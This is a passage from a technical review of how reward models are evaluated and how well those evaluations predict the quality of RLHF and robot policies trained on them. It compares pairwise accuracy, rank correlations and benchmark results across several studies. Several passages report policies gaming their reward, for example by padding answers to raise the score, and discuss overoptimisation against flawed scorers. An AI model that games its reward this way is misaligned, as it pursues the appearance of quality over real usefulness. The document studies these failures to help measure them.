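The bound holds for any method of training the scorer on the comparisons. It implies that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Data also has sharply diminishing returns under the bound, because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

In the experiments, the reference reward at the best $n$ (up to 8,192) followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt M$. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels contained noise. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is therefore weak for this proxy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better.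 Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses that imitates KL-penalised training. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Selection and training both move towards high-scoring responses, so errors on those responses should do more harm than errors elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tested this by ranking many responses per prompt by reference reward and building test pairs from particular parts of the ranking. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs combined a response from the middle with one from lower down.

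They suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so its outputs rank higher. That fits the PPO result but doesn't fully explain the best-of-n result. With 1,280 candidates, the selected response almost certainly comes from the top 1% by score, so the order of middling scores doesn't directly affect the choice. Accuracy on middling and poor responses may instead indicate how good a scorer is in general. It may also show that the scorer overrates some poor responses, which best-of-n would then pick.

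Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, provide a theoretical case for the importance of the top. Let the reference reward be an output's percentile among the starting policy's outputs, from 0 to 1, and suppose the scorer rearranges these percentiles. Write $f^{-1}(u)$ for the true percentile of the output that the scorer places at percentile $u$. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy under that penalty has an average reference reward of

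$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad\text{with weights}\quad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}.$$

The exponential gives far more weight to the top of the scorer's list. At $\beta=0.1$, an output at the very top counts about 148 times as much as one in the middle.

To see what this means for the test statistics, compare a scorer that reverses the order within the top half with one that reverses the order within the bottom half. Each misorders a quarter of all pairs. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The formula gives these average percentiles for policies at increasing KL divergence from the starting policy:

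| Scorer | Start | 0.6 nats | 1.3 nats | 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bottom half reversed | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top half reversed | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Reversing the order of outputs in the bottom half has little effect, while reversing it in the top half produces overoptimisation and eventually removes almost all the improvement. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a scorer which orders only the top 10% correctly comes close to the optimum at moderate divergence, even if it misgrades the rest. Their analysis assumes that the score depends only on the reference reward, which excludes a scorer that prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

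They also trained policies on rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks for each response. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them by adding criteria that distinguish two responses. It also judged the trained policies, so the same model's preferences shaped both the reward and the final evaluation, as in the design of Gao and colleagues. Refining the rubrics with one pair of responses from a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) worked better than using a pair from a weaker one (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The trained policy's win rate against a strong rival was 26.5% instead of 22.4% on medical prompts, and 36.8% instead of 33.5% on a general set. With four varied pairs of strong responses, the rate on medical prompts rose to 34.4%. This supports the theory, but the win rates alone don't show that the gains came from ranking the best responses more accurately, since better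 examples may improve how a rubric ranks all responses.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that wrong scores for outputs that the starting policy rarely produces have almost no effect on training, and excellent outputs are often rare. But the result applies to a limited amount of training, and the outputs must be exponentially rarer for it to hold as training gets longer. Zhang and colleagues instead analyse the optimal policy that training would eventually reach. Errors in scoring excellent outputs may therefore be harmless early in a run and dominate later.

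In both analyses, outputs that score below the starting policy's average generally don't gain probability, so the exact scores of poor outputs make little difference as long as they stay low. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses such results to build versions of pairwise accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated more strongly with the trained model's performance than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

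Beigi and colleagues report the main kinds of measure side by side. Their method, IR³, takes a model's responses from before and after RLHF and reconstructs the reward that would explain the change. They tested it on five known reward models and trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. The table's reward gap is how much less reference reward these policies earned than the policies trained on the known reward models.

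| Known reward model | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Top-10% agreement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 0.10 |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 0.13 |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 0.16 |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 0.26 |

All three measures rank the five cases in the same order as the reward gap, so the experiment can't show which measure best predicts the outcome. Pairwise accuracy adds little to Spearman correlation here, and top-10% agreement doesn't measure the order among the top responses.

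For normally distributed scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.9, close to the average in this experiment, the expected top-10% overlap is just under 70%. The reported average is 91%. If Beigi and colleagues computed the overlap as they describe, the reconstructed rewards were considerably more accurate at the top than their overall correlation implies, which may partly explain why the new policies did so well. The new policies earned an average reference reward of 4.41, compared with 4.55 for the original trained policies and 2.15 before training, a normalised drop ratio of 0.94.

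IR³ learned these rewards from the fully trained policy's responses, so their training data already included the kind of output that the new policies would move towards. A scorer tested before policy training lacks this advantage.

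## Trained language models judged by people and by tasks

A reference reward model can't show whether people like the trained policy's answers. Several teams have therefore trained one policy per reward model, scored the policies by human votes or task benchmarks, and checked which earlier measurement of the reward models predicted those scores.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues chose nine strong public reward models and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

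1. The untrained model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from users of Chatbot Arena, and 1,000 came from tests of general knowledge and mathematics.
2. The reward model scored the responses. The highest-scored one became the "chosen" response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" response.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained a copy of the model on these pairs. DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and it doesn't use the scores themselves.
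4. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The table compares each policy's Arena Score, calculated from the votes, with three earlier measurements of the reward model. Pairwise accuracy comes from a separate set of 16,038 human votes on answers by 20 language models, and the Spearman correlation compares two rankings of those models. AUC comes from tasks where a program can check the answer.

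| Reward model | Arena Score | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Athene-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
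| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters noticed. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 44 points between the best and worst policies mean that the best would win only about 56% of their direct comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

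Pairwise accuracy was the best predictor of the Arena Score. Frick and colleagues report a headline Pearson correlation of 0.77, though the overall accuracies in the table give 0.71. Spearman and Kendall rank correlations had almost no predictive value. On the published figures, they correlated with the Arena Score at −0.05 and 0.06.

On the tasks with checkable answers, AUC predicted the Arena Score better than the measures based on best-of-n curves, even on benchmarks where the other measures failed. Averaged over the five benchmarks, AUC had a correlation of 0.63 with the Arena Score. Frick and colleagues suggest that the best-of-n measures might be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

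A reward model's weakest category of prompts was also more informative than its average. The researchers put accuracy in six categories, including coding, mathematics and hard prompts, on a common scale, then summarised each reward model by its lowest category, its highest and various points in between. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 near the low end, and nearly all the other measures also predicted better there. The researchers attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any category. In this experiment it had little chance to do so, because the reward model scored only responses written before training began. A weak category could still harm training by adding badly chosen pairs to that part of the data.

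### Which units the correlation ranks

Spearman and Kendall measure how closely two rankings of the 20 language models match, one based on the reward model's picks in the 16,038 comparisons and the other on human votes. They don't measure how well the reward model ranks a policy's outputs to one prompt, so their failure does not necessarily contradict the case for ranking measures.

A scorer can rank language models correctly while being nearly useless for judging individual answers, because its mistakes average out. Suppose a scorer copies the human verdict 12% of the time and picks at random otherwise, so that it agrees with people on only 56% of comparisons. A language model that wins 70% of the human votes would win 52.4% of the scorer's, and one that wins 60% would win 51.2%. With enough comparisons, the scorer would put all 20 models in the right order, for a Spearman correlation of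 1.

Skywork-Gemma-27B comes close to this case. It has the highest Spearman correlation of the nine reward models but the lowest pairwise accuracy, and its policy did no better than the untrained model. It doesn't account for the whole result, because without it the correlation with the Arena Score is still 0.65 for accuracy and only 0.14 for Spearman.

A scorer could also rank language models correctly by detecting the style of the stronger ones. That wouldn't help in training, where all the outputs being compared come from one policy. The translation metric that used only the source sentence had the same problem.

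Pairwise accuracy, the measure that predicted the Arena Score, is a rescaled within-prompt rank correlation. Athene-70B's 66.6% corresponds to a correlation of 0.33, and Skywork-Gemma-27B's 56.6% to 0.13. The experiment therefore supports testing how well a scorer orders responses to the same prompt. It provides no evidence for classification accuracy at a fixed threshold, which wasn't among the measures.

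Even so, the accuracy test doesn't exactly match training, because the two responses in each vote came from different language models. The AUC test is closer in this respect because it uses 32 responses per prompt from a single model. It rescales the scores within each prompt before pooling them.

Rank correlation can also reveal a fault that pairwise accuracy misses. Frick and colleagues included a naive baseline that favours longer answers. It agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved. But its Spearman correlation was only 0.34, and it was right just 6% of the time when people had preferred the shorter answer. A policy trained on it would presumably have learned to pad its answers, although the researchers didn't test this.

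### How uncertain a correlation over nine scorers is

The experiment contains thousands of votes but only nine reward models, and the correlation has one data point per reward model. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ over $n$ scorers into a quantity that is roughly normally distributed:

$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

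For $r=0.77$ and $n=9$, $z$ is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The interval within 1.96 standard errors of $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95, so accuracy could be a weak predictor or an almost perfect one. For an observed correlation of zero, the interval runs from −0.66 to 0.66, so the near-zero result for Spearman doesn't rule out a useful relationship either.

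Williams's test can check whether accuracy predicts better than the league-table Spearman while allowing for the fact that both correlations use the same nine policies. On the published figures, it gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive but short of the conventional 5% standard. The other reasons for distrusting the league-table correlation as a test for training are stronger than the statistical evidence from this experiment.

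The 0.77 is also probably somewhat too high, because the best of many correlations tends to be inflated by chance. Frick and colleagues compared seven measures in seven categories of human preference data and five measures on five benchmarks. With nine scorers, the difference between 0.77 and the 0.80 for the weakest categories is far too small to support any conclusion. Raising the lower end of the interval from 0.22 to 0.67 would take about 90 reward models, each with its own training run and votes.

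Frick and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to a small number of reward models. They also warn that their results apply to one starting model and to DPO, which they ran off-policy, with all the training responses generated by the model before training began. PPO generates and scores new responses throughout training, so it may need different qualities in a reward model.

### Best-of-n and PPO give different answers

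Best-of-n needs no training, so researchers can test far more reward models with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, a reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and gets credit only if the correct one scores highest. Random guessing would get 25%. A reward model that scores the correct response above any given incorrect one 80% of the time would get at least 51%.

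The sixth domain, Ties, contains prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. It tests the spacing of a reward model's scores as well as their order, because the model has to score right answers above wrong ones and leave a larger gap between the two groups than it leaves among the right answers.

The benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result of best-of-16 selection on seven tasks. With 113 reward models, the approximate interval is 0.82 to 0.91, but this treats the reward models as independent, and those that share a base model or training data aren't fully independent. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but these got so many answers right that it mattered less which response the reward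 model picked. The correlation may not hold for such models.

They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models, and graded the policies on nine tasks. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO. Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and the PPO result. That correlation depends heavily on one reward model, which the researchers deliberately spoiled by training it on reversed preferences. It scored 6 on the benchmark, and the policy trained with it averaged 38.0. Without that reward model, the correlation with PPO is 0.21, while the correlation with best-of-16 is still 0.87.

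The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but it is little help in choosing among decent ones. Nine reward models with the same lineage as the policy and suitable training data scored between about 50 and 69 on it, but all of them led to PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7.

Five other reward models scored between 65 and 73 on the benchmark but did worse in PPO. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu, but their preference data (the Skywork collection) used different prompts from the PPO run. Some of the 17 reward models differ only in their starting model or their data, which makes the effect of that difference easier to see. The reward models in the next table were all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. Two figures in a cell come from two reward models with the same listed recipe.

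| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the Tulu data, switching the starting model to Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score by nine or ten points but lowered the PPO result by three or four. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also had the highest best-of-16 result, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.4 points above the untrained model. "Family" has a narrow meaning here, since Tulu and Llama Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training.

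The best-of-16 test and the PPO runs used the same Tulu model, so the Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the policy's original responses. The problem seems to have arisen as training changed the policy, which a test on the original responses couldn't have revealed. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but the experiment doesn't show whether this explains the gap.

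These results may also explain why accuracy did fairly well in the DPO experiment. That procedure was closer to best-of-n than to PPO, because there too the reward model scored only the untrained model's responses, and the highest-scoring of 16 became the chosen response.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench and the one by Frick and colleagues. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model rather than downloading the reward model itself.

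### Correlations from six scorers

A general benchmark might fail because it tests the wrong kind of quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on the preferences of individual users. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two otherwise good answers, one that meets a particular user's stated requirements and one written to ignore them. The best reward model reached about 76% accuracy in its strongest domain.

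To test whether this accuracy predicts how good the resulting answers are, they used reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model then judged the answers against each user's requirements. The table shows how closely each benchmark's ranking of the reward models matched their ranking by PPO result. The other two benchmarks are personalised datasets from earlier work.

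| Benchmark | NDCG | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.37 that Ma and colleagues call strong for their benchmark is based on only six reward models, three from the Skywork series and three from InternLM2. With six items, the Spearman formula becomes $1-\sum d_i^2/35$, so the squared rank differences add up to 22. About a quarter of random orderings would do at least as well. A correlation would have to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. Swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings can change the result by up to 0.29, which is more than the benchmark's lead over its closest rival.

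Such a swap could easily happen, because two of the Skywork reward models differ by only 0.1 percentage points in accuracy averaged over the benchmark's three domains. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure comes from hundreds of pairs and has a margin of error of about three points. That makes each reward model's accuracy fairly certain, but the test of whether accuracy predicts training results still rests on only six reward models.

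NDCG is so much higher than the Spearman correlation because it doesn't fall to zero for a useless ranking and gives most of the weight to the top. Suppose each of six scorers has a gain equal to the number of scorers below it in the true ranking, as in the earlier worked cases. A random order then has an average NDCG of 0.80, and the reverse of the true order still gets 0.61. Putting the best scorer first and the other five in reverse order gives an NDCG of 0.87, although the Spearman correlation is −0.14. An NDCG of 0.93 therefore shows mainly that the benchmark ranked the best reward models near the top. That result is useful to a developer who only wants the best one, but with six candidates it could also be luck.

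Another weakness of the comparison with the rival benchmarks is that the judge used the same user requirements that define a good response in Personalized RewardBench. This gave that benchmark an advantage over datasets with other users and criteria.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) provides better evidence that a benchmark should match the intended use. It tested 17 reward models by using each to train the same Tulu model with GRPO. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variance in the trained policies' results (a correlation above 0.77). Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% (a correlation below 0.32). With 17 reward models, the approximate interval for a correlation of 0.77 is 0.47 to 0.91, which is still wide but well above zero.

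### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The reward models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

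Lai and colleagues think RRM-32B often made the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, when a user is upset, a judge might choose a kind reply because it uses bullet points. Pairwise accuracy counts this choice as correct, but a policy trained with such a judge would learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

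Two judges aren't enough to establish the cause, and these two differ in other ways. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which could matter given Malik and colleagues' results. A more controlled comparison trains the same starting model as a judge in two ways, rewarding either correct choices alone or correct choices with matching reasons. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but 44.6% of the first version's correct choices had mismatched reasons, compared with 34.6% of the second's. Lai and colleagues report that judges trained on reasons led to consistently better policies. However, Gemini also wrote the reference explanations, so "the right reason" here means the reason Gemini would give.

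*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores were informative overall, but a higher score didn't always mean a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the score. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

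The ranking of reward models can also depend on when policy training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering, one specially trained and one off-the-shelf. The policy trained with the specially trained judge reached the higher peak, a rating of 803 from the reference judge, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, behind the other policy at 542. With judges that gave only a verdict, the policy trained with the specially trained version stayed ahead throughout. In another experiment, which used checkpoints from the training of one judge, the most accurate checkpoint wasn't the best one for training a policy.

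A study that reports only each policy's best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did for PPO, would not show a late decline like this one. The best checkpoint is the right outcome to predict if developers can recognise it and stop there. To do that, they need some measure of quality other than the reward, which may still be rising.

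## Robot and simulation studies that rank states, trajectories and policies

Robots learn faster with feedback during a task than with a single score at the end, which is what a chatbot's answer usually gets. Robot researchers therefore often train a scorer to return a continuous measure of progress for each camera image, such as how far a door has opened. There is no obvious threshold for calling a half-open door good or bad, so researchers mostly grade these scorers by rank correlation. Many tasks do have a natural threshold at the end, when the robot has either succeeded or failed.

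Some studies rank single states, meaning the situation at one moment, while others rank whole trajectories or the policies that produce them. A learned reward can rank one of these well and another badly.

### Progress measured by the clock

Value-order correlation (VOC) requires only videos of experts completing a task. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced it to test a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, as a scorer. The model estimates what percentage of the task is complete in each of 30 frames from a video. Ma and colleagues assume that an expert makes steady progress, so frame $t$ of $T$ has a true value of $t/T$. VOC is the rank correlation between the estimates $v_t$ and the chronological order:

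$$\mathrm{VOC}=\text{rank-correlation}\big(\operatorname{argsort}(v_1,\dots,v_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big),$$

where argsort lists the frames from the lowest estimate to the highest. The formula leaves open whether to use Spearman or Kendall and how to treat ties. If the sorting keeps tied frames in chronological order, a scorer that gives every frame the same value gets a perfect VOC of 1.

A scorer can also get a perfect VOC by returning values that rise steadily with time, whatever the video shows. The model Ma and colleagues used tended to do this when given the frames in order, so they shuffle all the frames except the first, which shows the model where the video starts. Without such a precaution, a scorer could return $t/T$ for frame $t$ of every $T$-frame video. Every 30-frame attempt would then get the same total, 15.5, whether the robot finished the task or dropped the object, and these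 totals would give GRPO no training signal. Poor attempts can expose this fault, because a good scorer should have a lower VOC on them.

Time is also an imperfect substitute for progress. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an expert policy that moves away from a drawer before closing it. The scorer's values fall at first and then rise, which is reasonable, but VOC would penalize the fall.

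Ma and colleagues chose VOC partly because training a policy for every task and robot would take too many resources. They did use the model's estimates to train some policies for real robots, and they state that VOC strongly predicts policy performance. However, their main experiments use only Gemini 1.5 Pro as the scorer, so the results are better evidence about which tasks and data suit that model than about how to choose between scorers.

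*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) later used the name VOC for a different measure, the Pearson correlation between a learned reward and the true reward of the same states. Its VOC and Pearson figures are identical in every table. This measure doesn't use time as the reference, and it penalises uneven spacing, which the original VOC ignores, so VOC figures from the two papers are not comparable.

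### States and trajectories

Rewards usually add up over a trajectory, so squaring them can reverse a choice between trajectories, as it did between policies P and Q. A trajectory with true rewards of 4, 4 and 4 beats one with 1, 1 and 9 by 12 to 11, but the squared rewards add up to 48 and 83. A scorer that returned the squares would order all six states correctly and still prefer the wrong trajectory. Adikari and colleagues use Spearman correlation over states as their main measure because they argue that preferences determine a reward only up to a change that preserves order. But squaring positive rewards preserves their order and can still change which trajectory is preferred.

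Errors in the learned reward also add up over a trajectory, and their effect depends on whether they cancel. Suppose each trajectory has 1,000 steps, the true reward has a variance of 1 across all states, and the average reward per trajectory has a variance of 0.1.

| Error in the score | Pearson correlation over states | Pearson correlation over trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each step, variance 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
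| Constant within a trajectory, variance 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Averaging over a trajectory nearly eliminates independent errors, just as a weak scorer's mistakes averaged out when it ranked language models. It doesn't remove errors that persist throughout the trajectory, such as extra reward for a particular style of movement.

LEMUR is a real example of the first pattern. The method learns a separate reward model for each of two scripted teachers with conflicting aims. In the Hopper simulation, one teacher mainly values speed and the other mainly values hop height. Each teacher compares 50-step segments of behaviour, and six policies learn from different mixtures of the two learned rewards. The table compares LEMUR with PbMORL, which treats all the comparisons as if they came from one teacher, and FPbRL, which trains a single policy with extra weight on the worse-off teacher.

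| Measure on Hopper | LEMUR | PbMORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, states | 0.945 | 0.512 | 0.648 |
| Kendall, trajectory returns | 0.914 | 0.347 | 0.933 |
| Kendall, discounted trajectory returns | 0.856 | 0.343 | 0.933 |
| Hypervolume of the policies, in millions | 3.67 | 2.27 | 0.07 |

A return is the total reward of a trajectory, and discounting gives later rewards less weight. For the two teachers, hypervolume measures the range of outcomes that the policies match or exceed, so it increases with both the performance and the variety of the policies.

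FPbRL's reward model was much worse than LEMUR's at ordering states, but at least as good at ordering trajectories. Its lead on undiscounted returns is negligible because the test used one trajectory from each of six policies, so reversing a single pair would change Kendall's tau by 0.13.

The paper has no equally clear example of the opposite pattern. In a drawer-closing simulation, LEMUR's Pearson correlation over states was 0.589, while its Kendall correlation over trajectories was 0.359. Most of that difference comes from how the two coefficients are calculated, since a Pearson correlation of 0.589 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.40 for normally distributed data.

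FPbRL ranked trajectories well but didn't produce good policies. Its comparison with LEMUR isn't a fair test of the reward, because FPbRL trained one policy with PPO, while LEMUR trained six with an algorithm that reuses past experience. LEMUR learned far more slowly when Adikari and colleagues switched it to PPO on another simulated robot. The standard deviation they report for FPbRL's hypervolume is also more than 60 times the mean, which suggests a misprint.

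LEMUR and PbMORL are easier to compare because both trained six policies with the same algorithm. On Hopper, LEMUR's reward models ranked states and trajectories much better, and its policies had a 62% larger hypervolume. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the two methods were nearly equal in ranking and hypervolume. On the drawer task, LEMUR ranked better but had a lower average hypervolume, with large variation between runs.

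Better ranking therefore accompanied better policies on Hopper, but the same method did better on both kinds of ranking, so we can't tell from this result which kind matters more. The reward models also kept learning during policy training, so their final correlations don't test whether correlations measured beforehand would have predicted the outcome.

### Accuracy by size of reward gap

Pairwise accuracy depends on how much the true rewards of the two states in a pair differ. Krack and colleagues measured this in simulation, where a formula gives the true reward of every state. Their scorer takes two camera images and a written goal, and they trained it on pairs of states from 24 manipulation tasks. On new trajectories, it ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. These figures use the best camera setup and prompt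 for each task, so they somewhat overstate typical accuracy.

Accuracy fell again for gaps above 0.7, which independent noise can't explain. If normally distributed noise gave an accuracy of 80% at a gap of 0.06, accuracy would be 95% at 0.12 and above 99% at 0.2. Krack and colleagues attribute the fall to expert policies that switch to random actions once they have solved a task. Two images can then look almost the same although the robot has just lost its grip on the object in one of them. Such mistakes are rare in a test made up mostly of smaller gaps, but they can mean confusing success with failure.

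Krack and colleagues also compute Kendall correlation within single trajectories. Their formula covers all pairs of states in a trajectory, although they describe the test as harder because it considers only consecutive states. Comparing only consecutive states would be even harder. The training trajectories have about 220 states on average, so if the reward rose evenly from 0 to 1, neighbouring states would differ by less than 0.005, which is half the smallest gap in the accuracy test. The average gap over all pairs would be about a third.

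A robot that acts at random makes little progress, so even states far apart in its trajectories have similar rewards. The Kendall correlation was much lower on these trajectories than on expert ones. This lower correlation matters when a policy learns from scratch, because its early behaviour is close to random.

But ranking within a trajectory is sometimes the easier test. On drawer-closing, a task left out of training, pairwise accuracy was 0.51, close to chance, while the Kendall correlation within trajectories was 0.47, or about 73% of pairs in the right order. The accuracy test includes pairs from different trajectories, much as a pooled correlation includes different prompts, so the scorer may have tracked progress within an attempt but been unable to compare attempts. Ties may also contribute to the gap, because the true reward for this task is mostly binary and the two measures treat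 ties differently.

Krack and colleagues trained policies with PPO on eight of the tasks, using the scorer only as an addition to the simulator's own success signal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earned an extra

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s),$$

where $\phi$ is the score and $\gamma$ the discount factor. When one adds up the discounted extras over a trajectory, all the intermediate scores cancel, so a policy gains nothing by lingering in an overrated state. In theory, errors in the scorer can slow training but can't change which policy is best. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to a scorer that sees images, because these can hide part of the state.

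Some tasks needed only the success signal, but most required either the scorer's additions or the hand-written reward, and no method solved the assembly task. The experiment shows that the scorer was useful for training, but because Krack and colleagues tested only one scorer, we can't tell whether a better-ranked one would have produced better policies.

### Human ratings and the 0.5 threshold

Other scorers judge a whole video. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 and to choose the better of two videos of the same task. GPT-5-mini supplied the training labels, but about 20% of its comparisons contradicted its ratings, so the researchers changed the ratings to agree with the comparisons. For example, if a video rated 3 loses to one rated 2, both ratings become 2.5, which rounds to 3.

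On 1,000 random test cases, the model's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for single scores and 0.55 for pairwise judgements. RoboReward, an earlier model of the same size, reached 0.38 and 0.49. Wang and colleagues emphasise that theirs was the only 4-billion-parameter model above 0.50. They call 0.50 the conventional threshold for a strong correlation but cite no source.

That threshold has no special meaning for training. With normally distributed scores and ratings, a Spearman correlation of 0.50 means about 67% of pairs are in the right order. Under the truth-plus-noise model, only about 27% of a gain in score would be real. The threshold also exaggerates the difference between the two models. If each figure comes from all 1,000 cases, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.59 for the new model and 0.44 to 0.54 for RoboReward.

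The figures 0.42 and 0.55 probably involve different comparisons, because the two videos in a pair always show the same task, while a random sample of single scores mixes different tasks. The gap between the figures alone is therefore not enough to conclude that pairwise judgements are more accurate.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward came closest to the human 1-to-5 ratings of robot videos, ahead of both of Wang and colleagues' models. But it was right on only 61% of video pairs, compared with 83% for the smaller of those two.

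Wang and colleagues also used each 4-billion-parameter reward model to train a video generator, which produces a video of a robot carrying out an instruction. Human judges preferred the version trained with the new reward model in about 69% of 68 comparisons (an approximate interval of 57% to 79%), but no robot carried out the generated actions. Here the better-ranked reward model gave the better result, though each model was used in only one training run. The new model did better on both single scores and pairwise judgements, so the test can't show which measure better predicts the result of training.

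### Comparing rewards by the policies they train

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rewards more directly in *WorldArena 2.0*. They trained robot policies inside seven learned simulators, on two tasks, using three kinds of reward: a learned visual scorer, a general vision-language model, and similarity to an image of the goal. They measured how often each policy succeeded in a conventional simulator. The learned visual scorer gave the highest success rate in 11 of the 14 combinations of simulator and task. For policies trained in Cosmos-Predict-2.5, the success rate at clicking a bell was 67% with the learned scorer, 63% with image similarity and 54% with the vision-language model. Each combination had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

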